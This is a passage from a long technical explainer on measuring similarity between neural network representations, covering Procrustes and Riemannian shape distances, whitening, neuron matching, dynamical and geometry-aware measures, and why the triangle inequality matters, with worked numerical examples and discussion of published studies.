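Layers of image-processing networks can be far wider. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so its output is a grid with several values, called channels, at each position. A layer with 128 channels on a 16 × 16 grid has 32,768 neurons if each value counts as a separate neuron, which is only one way to treat such layers. N³ is then about 35 trillion, and XᵀY has more than a billion entries.

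He and colleagues flattened their convolutional layers in this way and found that the decomposition took a lot of computation. For any layer with more than 1,000 activations, they kept only the 1,000 principal components with the most variance, which reduces N³ to a billion. They report that this preserved at least 75% of the variance in every representation they studied.

Discarding a quarter of a layer's variance puts the reduced version 30 degrees from the original. If a reduction turns X into X′ and keeps a share f of the variance, the best overlap between the two is ‖X′‖². Dividing by ‖X‖‖X′‖ gives ‖X′‖/‖X‖, which is √f, so the angle is arccos √f. Even when the reduction keeps 99% of the variance, the angle is 5.7 degrees.

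Reducing both layers this way can change the distance between them by up to the sum of their two angles, or 60 degrees if each keeps 75% of its variance. The four-input example shows that this maximum change can occur. If a program reduces X and Y to one component each, Y keeps its long direction and 80% of its variance. X spreads equally in all directions, so the program's choice is arbitrary, and any direction it chooses keeps 50% of the variance. The angle between the networks falls from 18.4 degrees to zero if the program keeps the direction in X that separates inputs 1 and 2, but rises to 90 degrees if it keeps the one that separates inputs 3 and 4.

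A tie at the cutoff matters much less in a real layer, where the thousandth component usually accounts for very little variance. But the thousands of components after it may together account for a lot, and a distance calculated without them compares only what remains of the two layers. A paper that reduces its layers should therefore report the share of variance kept, and ideally show that the distances barely change when more components are kept.

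M centered points span at most M − 1 dimensions, so with 500 inputs, a layer of 32,768 activations can be reduced to 499 components without losing any variance or changing any distance.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of networks. Williams and colleagues summarized recordings from each of 48 mouse brain regions by 100 principal components, then compared the regions, which makes 1,128 pairs. Their sample of 2,000 artificial networks makes almost two million pairs for each layer. Centering and reduction happen once per network, but every pair needs its own product and decomposition.

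### Software

The calculation takes a few lines of code in any language with a singular value decomposition routine. Several packages also implement it, but they preprocess the data differently.

In SciPy, `orthogonal_procrustes` returns the best orthogonal matrix and the sum of the singular values. It neither centers nor rescales the data, so the user has to center both matrices first and then put the sum into the formulas above. It also aligns its first argument to its second, the opposite of the convention here. `scipy.spatial.procrustes` returns the disparity, and it centers and rescales the data automatically. It requires matrices of equal width, and its documentation recommends adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. TorchMetrics' *Procrustes Disparity* computes the same measure in PyTorch. It handles many pairs at once and returns their average disparity by default.

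Shape analysis software usually treats mirror images as different. The R package shapes has one function for the full, partial, Riemannian and size-and-shape distances. Dryden documents in *Procrustes distance* that the function returns the full distance by default and treats mirror images as the same only on request. With those defaults, networks A and B would be 0.866 apart instead of zero. The Kendall shape space that Pereira and colleagues built into the Python package Geomstats also allows rotations but not reflections.

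Williams and colleagues wrote netrep, a Python package for comparing neural network representations. According to its guide, reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the code is preliminary and its interface is similar to that of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. The simplest option, `LinearMetric`, has a setting α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 it calculates the shape distances. At α = 0 it first rescales each cloud to spread equally in every direction, which gives the measure related to CCA. For the four-input example, the angle is 18.4 degrees at α = 1. It is zero at α = 0 because, after a quarter turn, X and Y differ only by a stretch along one axis, which the rescaling removes.

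## Which differences do the distances ignore, and should they?

The usual defense for ignoring position, size, rotation and reflection is that the next layer could undo any change in them. That layer first computes XW + b, where X is the matrix of activations, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. If one neuron's activations all rise by 10, changing b can cancel the increase. If all activations double, halving W cancels the change. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects the activations, giving XQ, replacing W with QᵀW cancels the change.

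By the same reasoning, though, a suitable W could cancel any invertible linear map, even one that squashes the cloud almost flat, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring only rotations. It also relies on weights the next layer could have had, rather than the weights it learned.

### Position and size

Centering subtracts the average response over the inputs the researcher chose. This removes constant offsets, which rarely help to tell inputs apart. But if the inputs are all photographs of cats, it also removes whatever response the layer gives to every cat, and two networks that differ only in that response count as identical. Williams and colleagues don't center the data when they match neurons one to one, so differences in baseline affect that distance.

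The Riemannian distance rescales the whole cloud of points by a single factor. This rescaling removes only the overall strength of the responses, so an input that produces a stronger response than the others still lies farther from the center.

The overall size of the activations can affect the output. Suppose two classifiers have the same output weights, but the activations in the last hidden layer of one are twice those of the other. Its scores are also twice as large, so a lead of 1 for "cat" over "dog" becomes a lead of 2. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "cat" rises from 73% to 88%. Yet the Riemannian distance between the two layers is zero. Many language models, however, normalize the activations before passing them to each layer. Doubling the activations then makes little difference to that layer, so the case for ignoring size is stronger.

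### Rotations and mirror images

A rotation preserves all distances and angles between the points. If a network places cats near dogs and far from cars, they stay that way after any rotation. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) allows only orthogonal maps for this reason, since a general linear map can change the distances and angles.

Reflections preserve distances and angles, but Kendall's original distance treats mirror images as different. Networks A and B, the mirror-image triangles from the earlier sections, are isosceles, so a rotation can lay one outline over the other, and only the labels will not match. If the triangles were scalene, with sides of three different lengths, no rotation could make even the outlines match.

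| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | −6 | −1 | 6 | −1 |

The sides of X are about 9.2, 10.4 and 10 long, and Y is its mirror image. Both clouds have a squared size of 98. XᵀY has the rows (−56, 0) and (0, 42), so its singular values are 56 and 42. Their sum equals the squared size, so both shape distances are zero when reflections are allowed.

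If only rotations are allowed, the best overlap is 56 − 42 = 14, so the cosine is 14/98, or 1/7, and the angle is 81.8 degrees. Since no two triangles can be more than 90 degrees apart, this triangle and its mirror image are almost as far apart as possible under Kendall's distance.

The minus sign comes from a general rule. For N neurons, the largest overlap that a rotation can achieve is

σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_(N−1) ± σ_N

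where σ_N is the smallest singular value and the sign is that of the determinant of XᵀY. A negative determinant means that the best orthogonal map includes a reflection. To turn it into a pure rotation, one direction has to be reversed, and reversing the direction with the smallest singular value costs least. The overlap falls by 2σ_N, and the squared Procrustes distance rises by 4σ_N. For the triangles that is 4 × 42 = 168.

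If XᵀY is rank-deficient, its smallest singular value, σ_N, is zero, so the sign of σ_N makes no difference. This is the earlier case of a spare dimension, and it arises with redundant neurons or too few inputs. Even with plenty of inputs, the smallest of 512 singular values is usually tiny compared with their sum. Kendall's distance and the network version therefore rarely differ much for wide layers, but they can differ a lot for layers reduced to two or three components.

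Allowing reflections still makes sense in principle, because swapping two neurons is a reflection. Two swaps in a row make a rotation, so a distance that allowed only rotations would ignore half of all possible reorderings of the neurons and count the other half as differences.

### How much freedom to allow

Williams and colleagues arrange the allowed maps as a ladder, from reorderings through orthogonal maps to any invertible linear map.

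Searching directly over all invertible maps would not give a proper distance. Williams and colleagues instead whiten each cloud, which means rescaling it to spread equally in every direction, and then look for the best orthogonal map. If an invertible linear map relates two clouds, only an orthogonal map separates them after whitening. The setting α from their software controls how far the whitening goes. For a centered matrix X, the transformed matrix is

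X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

The singular values of X measure its spread along each direction. The formula replaces each singular value s with αs + (1 − α), so values of α between 0 and 1 shrink the differences in spread without erasing them.

In the earlier example with four inputs, where X was a square and Y an elongated diamond, the angle gets smaller as the comparison allows more transformations.

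| Allowed maps | Angle between X and Y |
|---|---|
| Reorderings of neurons | 71.6° |
| Orthogonal maps (α = 1) | 18.4° |
| Orthogonal maps after partial whitening (α = 0.5) | 12.8° |
| Any invertible linear map (α = 0) | 0° |

Reordering does badly here because Y's first neuron falls where X's second neuron rises, and no reordering can change a sign.

Full whitening is risky with real data. It gives a direction in which the activations barely vary, perhaps only because of noise, as much weight as the direction in which they vary most. Williams and colleagues say that an α above 0 is typically necessary. With intermediate values, however, the result depends on the units of the activations, because the formula mixes each spread with the fixed number 1. If all of Y's activations were 100 times larger, the angle at α = 0.5 would return to about 18.4 degrees, as if there had been no whitening.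 Anyone who uses intermediate values should first bring all the networks to a common scale.

Extra freedom in the map can also make networks seem more alike than they are. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tests this on artificial pairs of 64-dimensional clouds whose true correlation is known. It fits each map on 50,000 points and measures similarity on other points. Orthogonal alignment underestimated the similarity by 0.004 on average, and adding a single overall scale factor changed nothing. Scaling each dimension separately overestimated it by 0.038, and a full linear map by 0.063. The relative error was largest when the clouds had little in common. For a true correlation of 0.1, the linear map gave 0.151. The clouds were already white, so the test measures the error from extra freedom only when there is no real difference in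 stretch for the looser maps to correct.

### Layers that process images

Neurons in image networks have positions. But if a researcher flattens a convolutional layer's grid of h × w positions and c channels into one row, an orthogonal map can mix the neurons regardless of position.

Suppose one layer outputs recognizable digits, and another outputs the same images with their pixels scrambled in the same way each time. The scrambling only reorders the flattened neurons, so both shape distances between the layers are zero. Williams and colleagues use stacked images of handwritten digits to show that flattened measures treat the scrambled versions as equivalent to the originals.

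Their alternative treats each position in each image as a separate row, so the table has m × h × w rows for m images and only c columns. The orthogonal map can then mix channels but can't move anything from one position to another. The full version also searches for the best horizontal and vertical shift of the whole grid, so it ignores a pattern's overall displacement. In trained networks the best shifts were usually close to zero, so Williams and colleagues dropped the search in their large survey.

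This also greatly reduces the computation. For the earlier layer with 128 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, the decomposition takes about 2 million operations instead of 35 trillion, and computing the table of overlaps for 10,000 images takes about 42 billion instead of 11 trillion. However, the two layers need grids of the same size, or their rows don't correspond.

### Do individual neurons matter?

The main objection to the shape distances is that they ignore rotation, even though a layer's axes may be meaningful. In the four-input example, X's first neuron responds only to inputs 1 and 2, and its second only to inputs 3 and 4. After a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to all four inputs. The shape distances between the original and rotated versions are zero, but a researcher who studies single neurons would describe the two versions quite differently.

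Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, detect edges at particular angles. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to these filters, which left hardly any trace of the edge detectors. Yet the original and rotated filters are equivalent under Procrustes distance, CKA and CCA.

They propose a distance that ignores the order of neurons but not rotations. For layers of equal width, it finds the best one-to-one matching. For unequal widths, they borrow from the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move goods from warehouses to customers. Each neuron in a layer of N_x neurons holds 1/N_x units of material, and each neuron in the other layer needs 1/N_y units. If P_ij is the amount that goes from neuron i to neuron j, and x_i and y_j are the columns of their responses, the soft matching distance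 is the square root of the smallest possible value of

Σ P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²

A companion score replaces the squared distance with the correlation between neurons. The score is 0.71 for X and its 45-degree rotation, and 1 for a perfect match.

Splitting the material avoids a problem with simpler methods, which match each neuron to its most similar partner even though a very wide layer contains a good partner for almost any neuron. Khosla and Williams construct two layers of three neurons that have nothing in common, and a third layer of six neurons that contains copies of both. Under the simpler methods, each small layer matches the large one perfectly, even though the small layers don't match each other. Soft matching gives each small layer a score of 0.5 with the large one.

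Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained networks share their axes by gradually rotating one network's activations from the original axes to random ones and tracking the score. The score fell steadily, whereas the rotation would have made no systematic difference if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and for networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

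A likely reason is that networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The common ReLU function replaces negative activations with zero, so it turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The order of rotation and ReLU matters, so the neuron axes are not interchangeable with other directions during the computation. The next layer can undo a rotation applied after ReLU, but a rotated layer generally has negative activations, which ReLU cannot produce.

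These results show that the axes agree more than chance would predict, but they fall well short of showing that most of the structure lies in them. They also come from image networks. McCann found that a single rotation carried an autoencoder from one run of Pythia-70m to another, which suggests that the structure doesn't depend mainly on the axes, at least in that language model.

Matching neurons also has a weakness if networks store features in superposition. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that two networks can then have the same features but poorly matching neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature and its best match in the other mixes three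 features equally, their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks that differed only in their random seed arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a match in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. They then used sparse autoencoders to recover the separate features and matched those instead of the neurons. The matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because they had few features in common. The deep layers of larger image networks also matched better when their recovered features were compared.

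Neuron matching has this problem, and allowing rotations doesn't solve it. Suppose four features vary independently and by the same amount. In one network, neuron 1 adds features 1 and 2, and neuron 2 adds features 3 and 4. In another, neuron 1 adds features 2 and 3, and neuron 2 adds features 4 and 1. Every neuron in the first network has a correlation of 0.5 with every neuron in the second, so the soft matching score is 0.5. The best rotation also gives a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, because a rotation can't separate features that a neuron has already added together.

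Wu and colleagues compared measures with different degrees of freedom on 35 image models trained on the same ImageNet pictures. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested how well each measure separated the families. Their statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores.

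| Measure | Freedom of the map | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Pairs individual neurons | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Orthogonal | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Any linear map | 2.09 |

The two variants of CCA did even worse, at 1.55 and 1.02. In brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 photographs, the stricter measures also separated regions of the visual cortex better.

Ignoring rotations does not by itself erase what distinguishes the families. CKA ignores rotations completely, and its d′ was 3.91, higher than that of soft matching. Wu and colleagues computed their Procrustes score by finding the best rotation and then averaging the correlations between matching neurons. This score is not a shape distance, and it gives a neuron that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot. Separating the families well makes a measure better only if the families really do work differently,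 which Wu and colleagues assume.

### Order in time

All the measures so far treat the inputs as a list of labeled points. Shuffling the rows of both matrices in the same way does not change their values, even if the rows are successive moments in a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself. A recurrent network's computation depends on how each state leads to the next, and two networks can follow the same path for different reasons. Similarly, a ball may follow a curve because it lies in a groove or because someone is pushing it. A small nudge would distinguish the two cases, since only the ball in the groove would return to the curve.

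Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules of motion instead of the paths. It first combines each moment's activity with that of several earlier moments, because a long enough history can make the next step of a complicated system close to a linear function of the past. It then fits a matrix A that predicts the next step. For two networks with matrices A_x and A_y, the distance is the smallest value of

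‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖

over all orthogonal matrices C. The matrix C appears twice because a change of coordinates affects both the current state and the predicted one. Unlike the Procrustes problem, this one has no known general formula for the best C, so a program has to search for it step by step.

The clearest example of DSA separating networks that Procrustes does not is a test on three kinds of noisy decision-making system. After a nudge, one kind moves toward one of two stable states, another stays where the nudge left it, and the third returns to its starting point. Ostrow and colleagues chose inputs that gave all three indistinguishable average paths. Procrustes distances between these averages did not distinguish the systems, while a simple classifier based on DSA distances identified them almost perfectly. DSA had one advantage in this comparison, because it used the individual noisy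 runs, which show how each system responds to nudges from the noise. Averaging had removed that information before the Procrustes comparison.

Conversely, Procrustes distance can detect real differences in shape that have little to do with how networks perform a task. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest value, 1 or −1, in each of three streams of pulses. All the networks did this with eight stable states, one for each combination of values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, whereas the DSA distances between them were close to zero.

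In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) criticize DSA's choice of which differences to ignore. They use a standard definition in which two systems have the same dynamics if some relabeling of states turns one into the other. Such a relabeling may stretch one part of the space and compress another, which an orthogonal C usually can't reproduce. When they applied a smooth relabeling of this kind to simple systems, the DSA distance between equivalent systems rose above zero.

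The opposite error, treating different systems as the same, is also possible. For example, one system shifts endless sequences of two symbols along by one place, and another does the same with three symbols. The infinite versions of their matrices match exactly under the counterpart of an orthogonal map. But no relabeling can turn one system into the other, because 2ⁿ sequences repeat every n steps in one and 3ⁿ in the other. Godara and colleagues propose searching only over maps that come from a relabeling. This worked much better in their tests, but they had supplied a family of relabelings that contained the right one. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues point out that DSA also doesn't consider how inputs affect the dynamics.

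### Neighboring inputs

The inputs often have neighbors as well as labels. Photographs of a face turning slowly from left to right form a continuous curve, which a network bends and stretches. Shape distances compare straight-line distances between the resulting points, but distances along the curve can be quite different. If we bend a strip of paper of length π into a half circle, its ends are 2 apart in a straight line but still π apart along the strip.

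Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare networks using distances measured along the surface that each network's representations form. Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), counts a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up as identical, while the Procrustes distance between them is large.

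At each input, MSA measures how far each network's activations move when the input changes by a small step in each direction. It then finds the directions in which one network stretches these steps most and least relative to the other. If the largest relative stretch is 2 and the smallest is 1, the local distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the two stretches are equal, the local distance is zero. The distance between the networks is the average of the local distances over all the inputs.

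Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared Procrustes and MSA on small networks with one hidden layer, trained to sort points on a square into classes. Networks that start with small random weights tend to learn features suited to the task (rich learning), while those that start with large weights stay close to their random starting point (lazy learning). Rich and lazy networks were almost identical under Procrustes, but under MSA they were much less similar than networks of the same kind with different seeds. The rich networks had stretched the square near the boundaries between classes and gathered the points of each class together, but these changes barely affected the overall shape of the cloud.

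MSA also separated recurrent networks from state-space models, another architecture for sequences, after both had learned to remember two angles, and it separated trained models from untrained ones. Under DSA, by contrast, untrained recurrent networks were the most similar to trained state-space models.

The method uses only the ratio between the smallest and largest relative stretch, so it ignores some differences that may matter. For example, a network that magnifies one region equally in all directions is at distance zero from one that doesn't. The method also needs more than the two tables of activations that Procrustes distance uses. The researcher must be able to calculate how the activations change with small changes in the input, and must know which small changes lead to other realistic inputs. That is easy for points on a square but hard for photographs, where Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino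 suggest studying a few chosen directions at a time. For brain recordings, the researcher must first fit a model of the responses, which usually takes densely sampled data.

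## Why does it matter that shape distance is a true metric?

Once researchers have decided which differences to ignore, they still have to turn the remaining difference into a number, and not every such number behaves like a distance. Mathematicians call a distance d a metric if it meets three conditions:

- Equivalence: d(X, Y) is zero if X and Y are equivalent, and only then.
- Symmetry: d(X, Y) = d(Y, X).
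- The triangle inequality: d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y) for every Z, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Shape distances can be zero between two different matrices, for example when one is a rotated copy of the other. They are therefore metrics on classes of equivalent matrices, such as Kendall's shapes, and not on the matrices themselves.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

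Raw subtraction fails the equivalence condition because it puts networks A and B 4.69 apart even though they differ only in the order of their neurons. Linear regression fails symmetry because its score depends on which network predicts the other.

Most clustering programs take one number per pair of representations, so anyone who uses regression has to combine the scores from the two directions first, which loses information. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) measures how well a model's units predict recorded neurons and how well the neurons predict the units, and also combines the two results by their harmonic mean. If the predictions explain 80% of the variance in one direction and 20% in the other, the harmonic mean is 32% whichever direction has the lower score. A symmetric score is therefore useful for clustering but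 can hide which direction was predicted poorly, which a neuroscientist wants to know.

The triangle inequality matters most when a program sorts many networks into groups. Suppose it groups networks X and Y because each is 10 degrees from Z. By the triangle inequality, X and Y are at most 20 degrees apart, so they belong together. Without it, X and Y might have nothing in common, as happened with the simple neuron matching described earlier, where two unrelated layers each matched a larger third layer perfectly.

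Human judgments of similarity can also violate the triangle inequality, as the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977. Jamaica seems similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba seems similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia do not seem alike at all. A violation can therefore be a sign that a measure relies on different features for different pairs.

The triangle inequality can also save computation. If a new network is 50 degrees from Z and an old one is 10 degrees from Z, the new and old networks must be at least 40 degrees apart. A program looking for the new network's nearest neighbor can skip the old one if it has already found a network closer than 40 degrees.

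### Why the best alignment gives a metric

Williams and colleagues prove that the distance between two clouds after alignment satisfies the three conditions if the allowed maps form a group and are isometries, meaning that they preserve distances. This needs proof because each pair gets its own alignment, so the distances could easily violate the conditions otherwise.

Let g be any metric on matrices, and let d(X, Y) be the smallest value of g(X, YT) over all allowed maps T.

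*Equivalence.* Since g is a metric, d(X, Y) is zero exactly when some allowed map T turns Y into X. The allowed maps form a group, so they include the identity, inverses and compositions. This makes the relation reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides the matrices into separate classes. Replacing Y with an equivalent matrix leaves the same set of aligned versions to compare with X, so d depends only on the classes.

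*Symmetry.* Let T be the best map for aligning Y to X. Applying T⁻¹ to both matrices gives g(X, YT) = g(XT⁻¹, Y), by the isometry property. T⁻¹ is also an allowed map, by the group property, so the best map for aligning X to Y does at least as well as T⁻¹, and d(Y, X) ≤ d(X, Y). Exchanging X and Y gives the opposite inequality, so the two distances are equal.

*Triangle inequality.* Let S be the best map for aligning Z to X, and R the best for aligning Y to Z. By the group property, applying R and then S is an allowed way to align Y to X, though perhaps not the best. Therefore

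d(X, Y) ≤ g(X, YRS) ≤ g(X, ZS) + g(ZS, YRS)

The second step uses the triangle inequality for g, with ZS as the intermediate point. In the last term, S multiplies both matrices, so the isometry property lets us remove it, leaving g(Z, YR). The right-hand side is then d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

If g is the Frobenius norm of the difference, d is the Procrustes distance. If g is the angle between two pre-shapes, d is the Riemannian shape distance, but then we also need to know that angles obey the triangle inequality. Let a be the angle between X and Y, and b the angle between Y and Z, all of size 1. We can write X as Y cos a + U sin a, and Z as Y cos b + V sin b, where U and V have size 1 and are at right angles to Y. The overlap between X and Z is then

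cos a cos b + ⟨U, V⟩ sin a sin b

where ⟨U, V⟩ is the overlap between U and V. It cannot be less than −1, so the whole expression is at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which equals cos(a + b). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so X and Z are at most a + b apart. (If a + b exceeds 180 degrees, there is nothing to prove. The *Supplementary Information* gives the same argument but leaves out the rescaling of U and V to size 1, which it needs.)

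Both properties are necessary. If we also allow maps to enlarge or shrink the cloud by any factor, they still form a group but are no longer isometries. In the earlier example of a square X and an elongated diamond Y, fitting Y to X then leaves a distance of 0.63, while fitting X to Y leaves a distance of 1, so the distance is no longer symmetric.

Suppose instead that we allow only rotations of up to 30 degrees. These are isometries, and each can be undone, but two in a row can add up to 60 degrees, so they don't form a group. Take a flat cloud of size 1, a copy turned by 30 degrees and another turned by 60. Each neighboring pair is at distance zero, but the first and last are 0.52 apart, because the best allowed rotation leaves them misaligned by 30 degrees.

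### A violation in numbers

Many papers turn a similarity score into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from 1. The result can violate the triangle inequality even when the score is the cosine of an angle that satisfies it. For example, suppose three unit vectors in a plane point at 0°, 30° and 60°. The cosine of 30° is about 0.866, so 1 − cosine is about 0.134 for each pair of neighbors. For the outer pair it is 0.5, almost twice the sum of the other two values.

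Three layers of two neurons each can have exactly these distances. In each layer, neuron 1 responds to four inputs with c, −c, 0 and 0, and neuron 2 responds with 0, 0, s and −s. If c and s are proportional to the cosine and sine of 0°, 30° and 60° in turn, the pairwise Riemannian shape distances between the layers are 30°, 30° and 60°. The table shows the results for each version of the distance.

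| Quantity | Each short step | Sum of the steps | Direct distance | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemannian distance, θ | 30° | 60° | 60° | Holds |
| Partial Procrustes, 2 sin(θ/2) | 0.518 | 1.035 | 1 | Holds |
| Full Procrustes, sin θ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.866 | Holds |
| 1 − cos θ | 0.134 | 0.268 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Squared partial distance, 2 − 2 cos θ | 0.268 | 0.536 | 1 | Fails |
| Disparity, sin²θ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Fails |

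The squared Procrustes distance that Ding and colleagues report, the disparity that SciPy returns, and 1 − cos θ all violate the triangle inequality. For small angles, all three grow roughly with the square of the angle θ, so halving the angle divides them by about four, and many short steps can add up to far less than the direct route. For example, sixty steps of one degree add up to 0.009 in 1 − cos θ, compared with 0.5 for the direct route. Taking the square root of the squared Procrustes distance or the SciPy disparity fixes the problem.

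These failures are milder than the failure of neuron matching, because the angle θ is still a metric. If two networks each have a 1 − cos θ of s with a third, the triangle inequality for angles implies that the value between them is at most 2s(2 − s), just under 4s. Two networks within 0.1 of a third can therefore be up to 0.38 apart, which is more than the 0.2 a metric would allow but still too close for them to be unrelated.

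### Mouse brains and 2,000 networks

Williams and colleagues checked how often such violations occur in practice. Their biological data came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings from mice. The inputs were the 1,600 frames of a two-minute film clip, and they averaged each region's responses over ten showings. The artificial networks were 2,000 image classifiers chosen at random from NAS-Bench-101, a database of more than 420,000 networks with different architectures. They compared these networks at five layers, and the computing for this part, including pilot runs and unpublished experiments, took 260 core-years.

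The older score they tested was 1 minus the average canonical correlation. They computed it with α = 1, which means no whitening, so it equals 1 − cos θ in the table above. They counted a pair of networks as a violation if the scores from one to the other through at least one other network added up to less than the pair's direct score.

Among the mouse regions, 17 of 1,128 pairs (1.5%) had a violation. In the first layer of the artificial networks, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs (about 10%) had one. Williams and colleagues had expected more violations in large collections with many similar networks. A pair of mouse regions has 46 possible detours, while a pair from the 2,000 networks has 1,998. A standard version of RSA, which compares the rank order of dissimilarities between inputs, had violations in 14 of the 1,128 mouse pairs.

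They then clustered the mouse regions into a tree, once with 1 − cos θ and once with the angle θ itself. The two trees were about 85.1% similar. This doesn't show which tree is better, and the difference depends on the clustering method. They used Ward's method, which merges the two clusters whose combination adds the least spread, so its results depend on the sizes of the distances. Methods that merge clusters by their closest or farthest members depend only on the order of the distances. They would group the regions identically under both measures, because θ and 1 − cos θ rank pairs in the same order.

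#### Turning distances into coordinates

Many statistical tools, including regression, need a list of coordinates for each network instead of a table of distances. Multidimensional scaling produces these coordinates by placing each network at a point in ordinary flat space, then moving the points until the straight-line distances between them match the shape distances as closely as possible.

Even when a distance is a true metric, points in flat space can't always reproduce it exactly. Suppose networks P, Q and R are each at distance 1 from Z and at distance 2 from one another. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but in flat space Z would have to be the midpoint between P and Q and also between P and R, which would put Q and R in the same place. Whether shape distances fit into flat space therefore has to be tested by experiment.

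Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough for a good fit. They measured distortion as the ratio of the shape distance to the straight-line distance, or its inverse, whichever was larger. With enough dimensions, 95% of the distances were off by at most about 5% for the mouse regions and 10% for the artificial networks. Two dimensions, the usual choice for a picture, distorted the distances badly. Williams and colleagues recommend scaling to 20 dimensions and then using principal component analysis to draw a two-dimensional view. For the mouse data, this view looked quite different from a map scaled directly to two dimensions.

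In that view, cortical regions were separate from subcortical ones, and the layers of a single region, such as the primary visual cortex, lay close together. The distances therefore reflected some of the anatomy, even though they came only from responses to the film.

The coordinates also predicted each region's place in an anatomical hierarchy, which other researchers had derived from the wiring between regions. Williams and colleagues used 29 regions for this analysis, leaving out two with extreme hierarchy scores. Their account of the method mentions no test on held-out regions, and a flexible regression on 20 coordinates can easily fit 29 numbers, so the result is weak evidence of predictive power.

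The evidence for the artificial networks is stronger. Williams and colleagues trained a regression on 80% of the networks, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the rest. It predicted the networks' accuracy on test images moderately well, even from the first layer, which was surprising because that layer has the same design in every network. Williams and colleagues attribute the differences in the first layer to training signals from the layers above, whose designs do differ. Networks that were close together in one layer also tended to be close in the others.

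These results show that shape distances carry useful information, but not that the triangle inequality is the reason. Williams and colleagues report no comparison with coordinates derived from 1 − cos θ, which might have predicted accuracy just as well.

### A convenience or a sign of relevance?

A distance can meet all three conditions and still fail to distinguish a slight difference from a large one. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, give the example of a distance that is 0 for equivalent networks and 1 for all others. They also require the distance between two networks to equal the length of the shortest path between them, a condition that the Riemannian shape distance meets.

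The triangle inequality is also easy to obtain. Taking the arccosine of the average canonical correlation gives a metric, and the same works for CKA. Even a table of distances that don't come from any geometry can be repaired. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020) notes that adding a small constant to every entry removes the violations left by an approximate repair. In the 30-degree example, adding 0.232 to each value of 1 − cos θ gives 0.366, 0.366 and 0.732, which just satisfy the inequality, but the table contains no more information about the networks than before.

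The triangle inequality also does little to constrain the distances between networks that are far apart. If every distance in a collection lies between 40 and 80 degrees, no triangle can violate the inequality. Two networks that are each 40 degrees from a third may be 80 degrees from each other, close to the maximum of 90.

Measures that are not metrics can also do well in practice. Wu and colleagues compared 35 image models and found that RSA separated the model families better than any other single measure, with a d′ of 3.95, just ahead of CKA. Their Procrustes score produced only diffuse clusters, but it isn't a shape distance, so this comparison isn't a fair test of the metric property. However, a score that combined all their measures reached a d′ of 12.42, and they built it from values of 1 minus similarity without requiring the triangle inequality.

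Choi and colleagues describe a similar case in anatomy, in which clustering by continuous Procrustes distance, a version for whole surfaces, failed to separate the groups meaningfully.

Researchers who design new measures still prove the triangle inequality. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do so for MSA, their measure of local stretching. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) extends the shape distances to networks whose responses vary at random, and the new distances also satisfy the inequality. Proving it is reasonable if the aim is to cluster or search thousands of networks. But θ and 1 − cos θ give the same answer about which of two networks is more like a third.

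Williams and colleagues don't claim that being a metric makes a distance relevant to what networks compute. An important limitation, they say, is that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses, though it may reveal more about how the network implements that algorithm. Their experiments used only linear alignments, which may miss important structure, and the distances don't directly capture topology, such as whether a cloud of points forms a ring. They regard the flat coordinates as a practical approximation and would prefer statistical methods designed for curved spaces.

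## What do paths and averages in shape space reveal about networks?

A distance measures how much two networks differ, but not how. The Riemannian shape distance is also the length of a path through shape space, and that path has a direction and passes through a series of shapes. Researchers can use this information to test whether two changes in training affect a network in the same way, find which inputs a change affects most, and see what the average of many networks looks like.

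### Shortest paths

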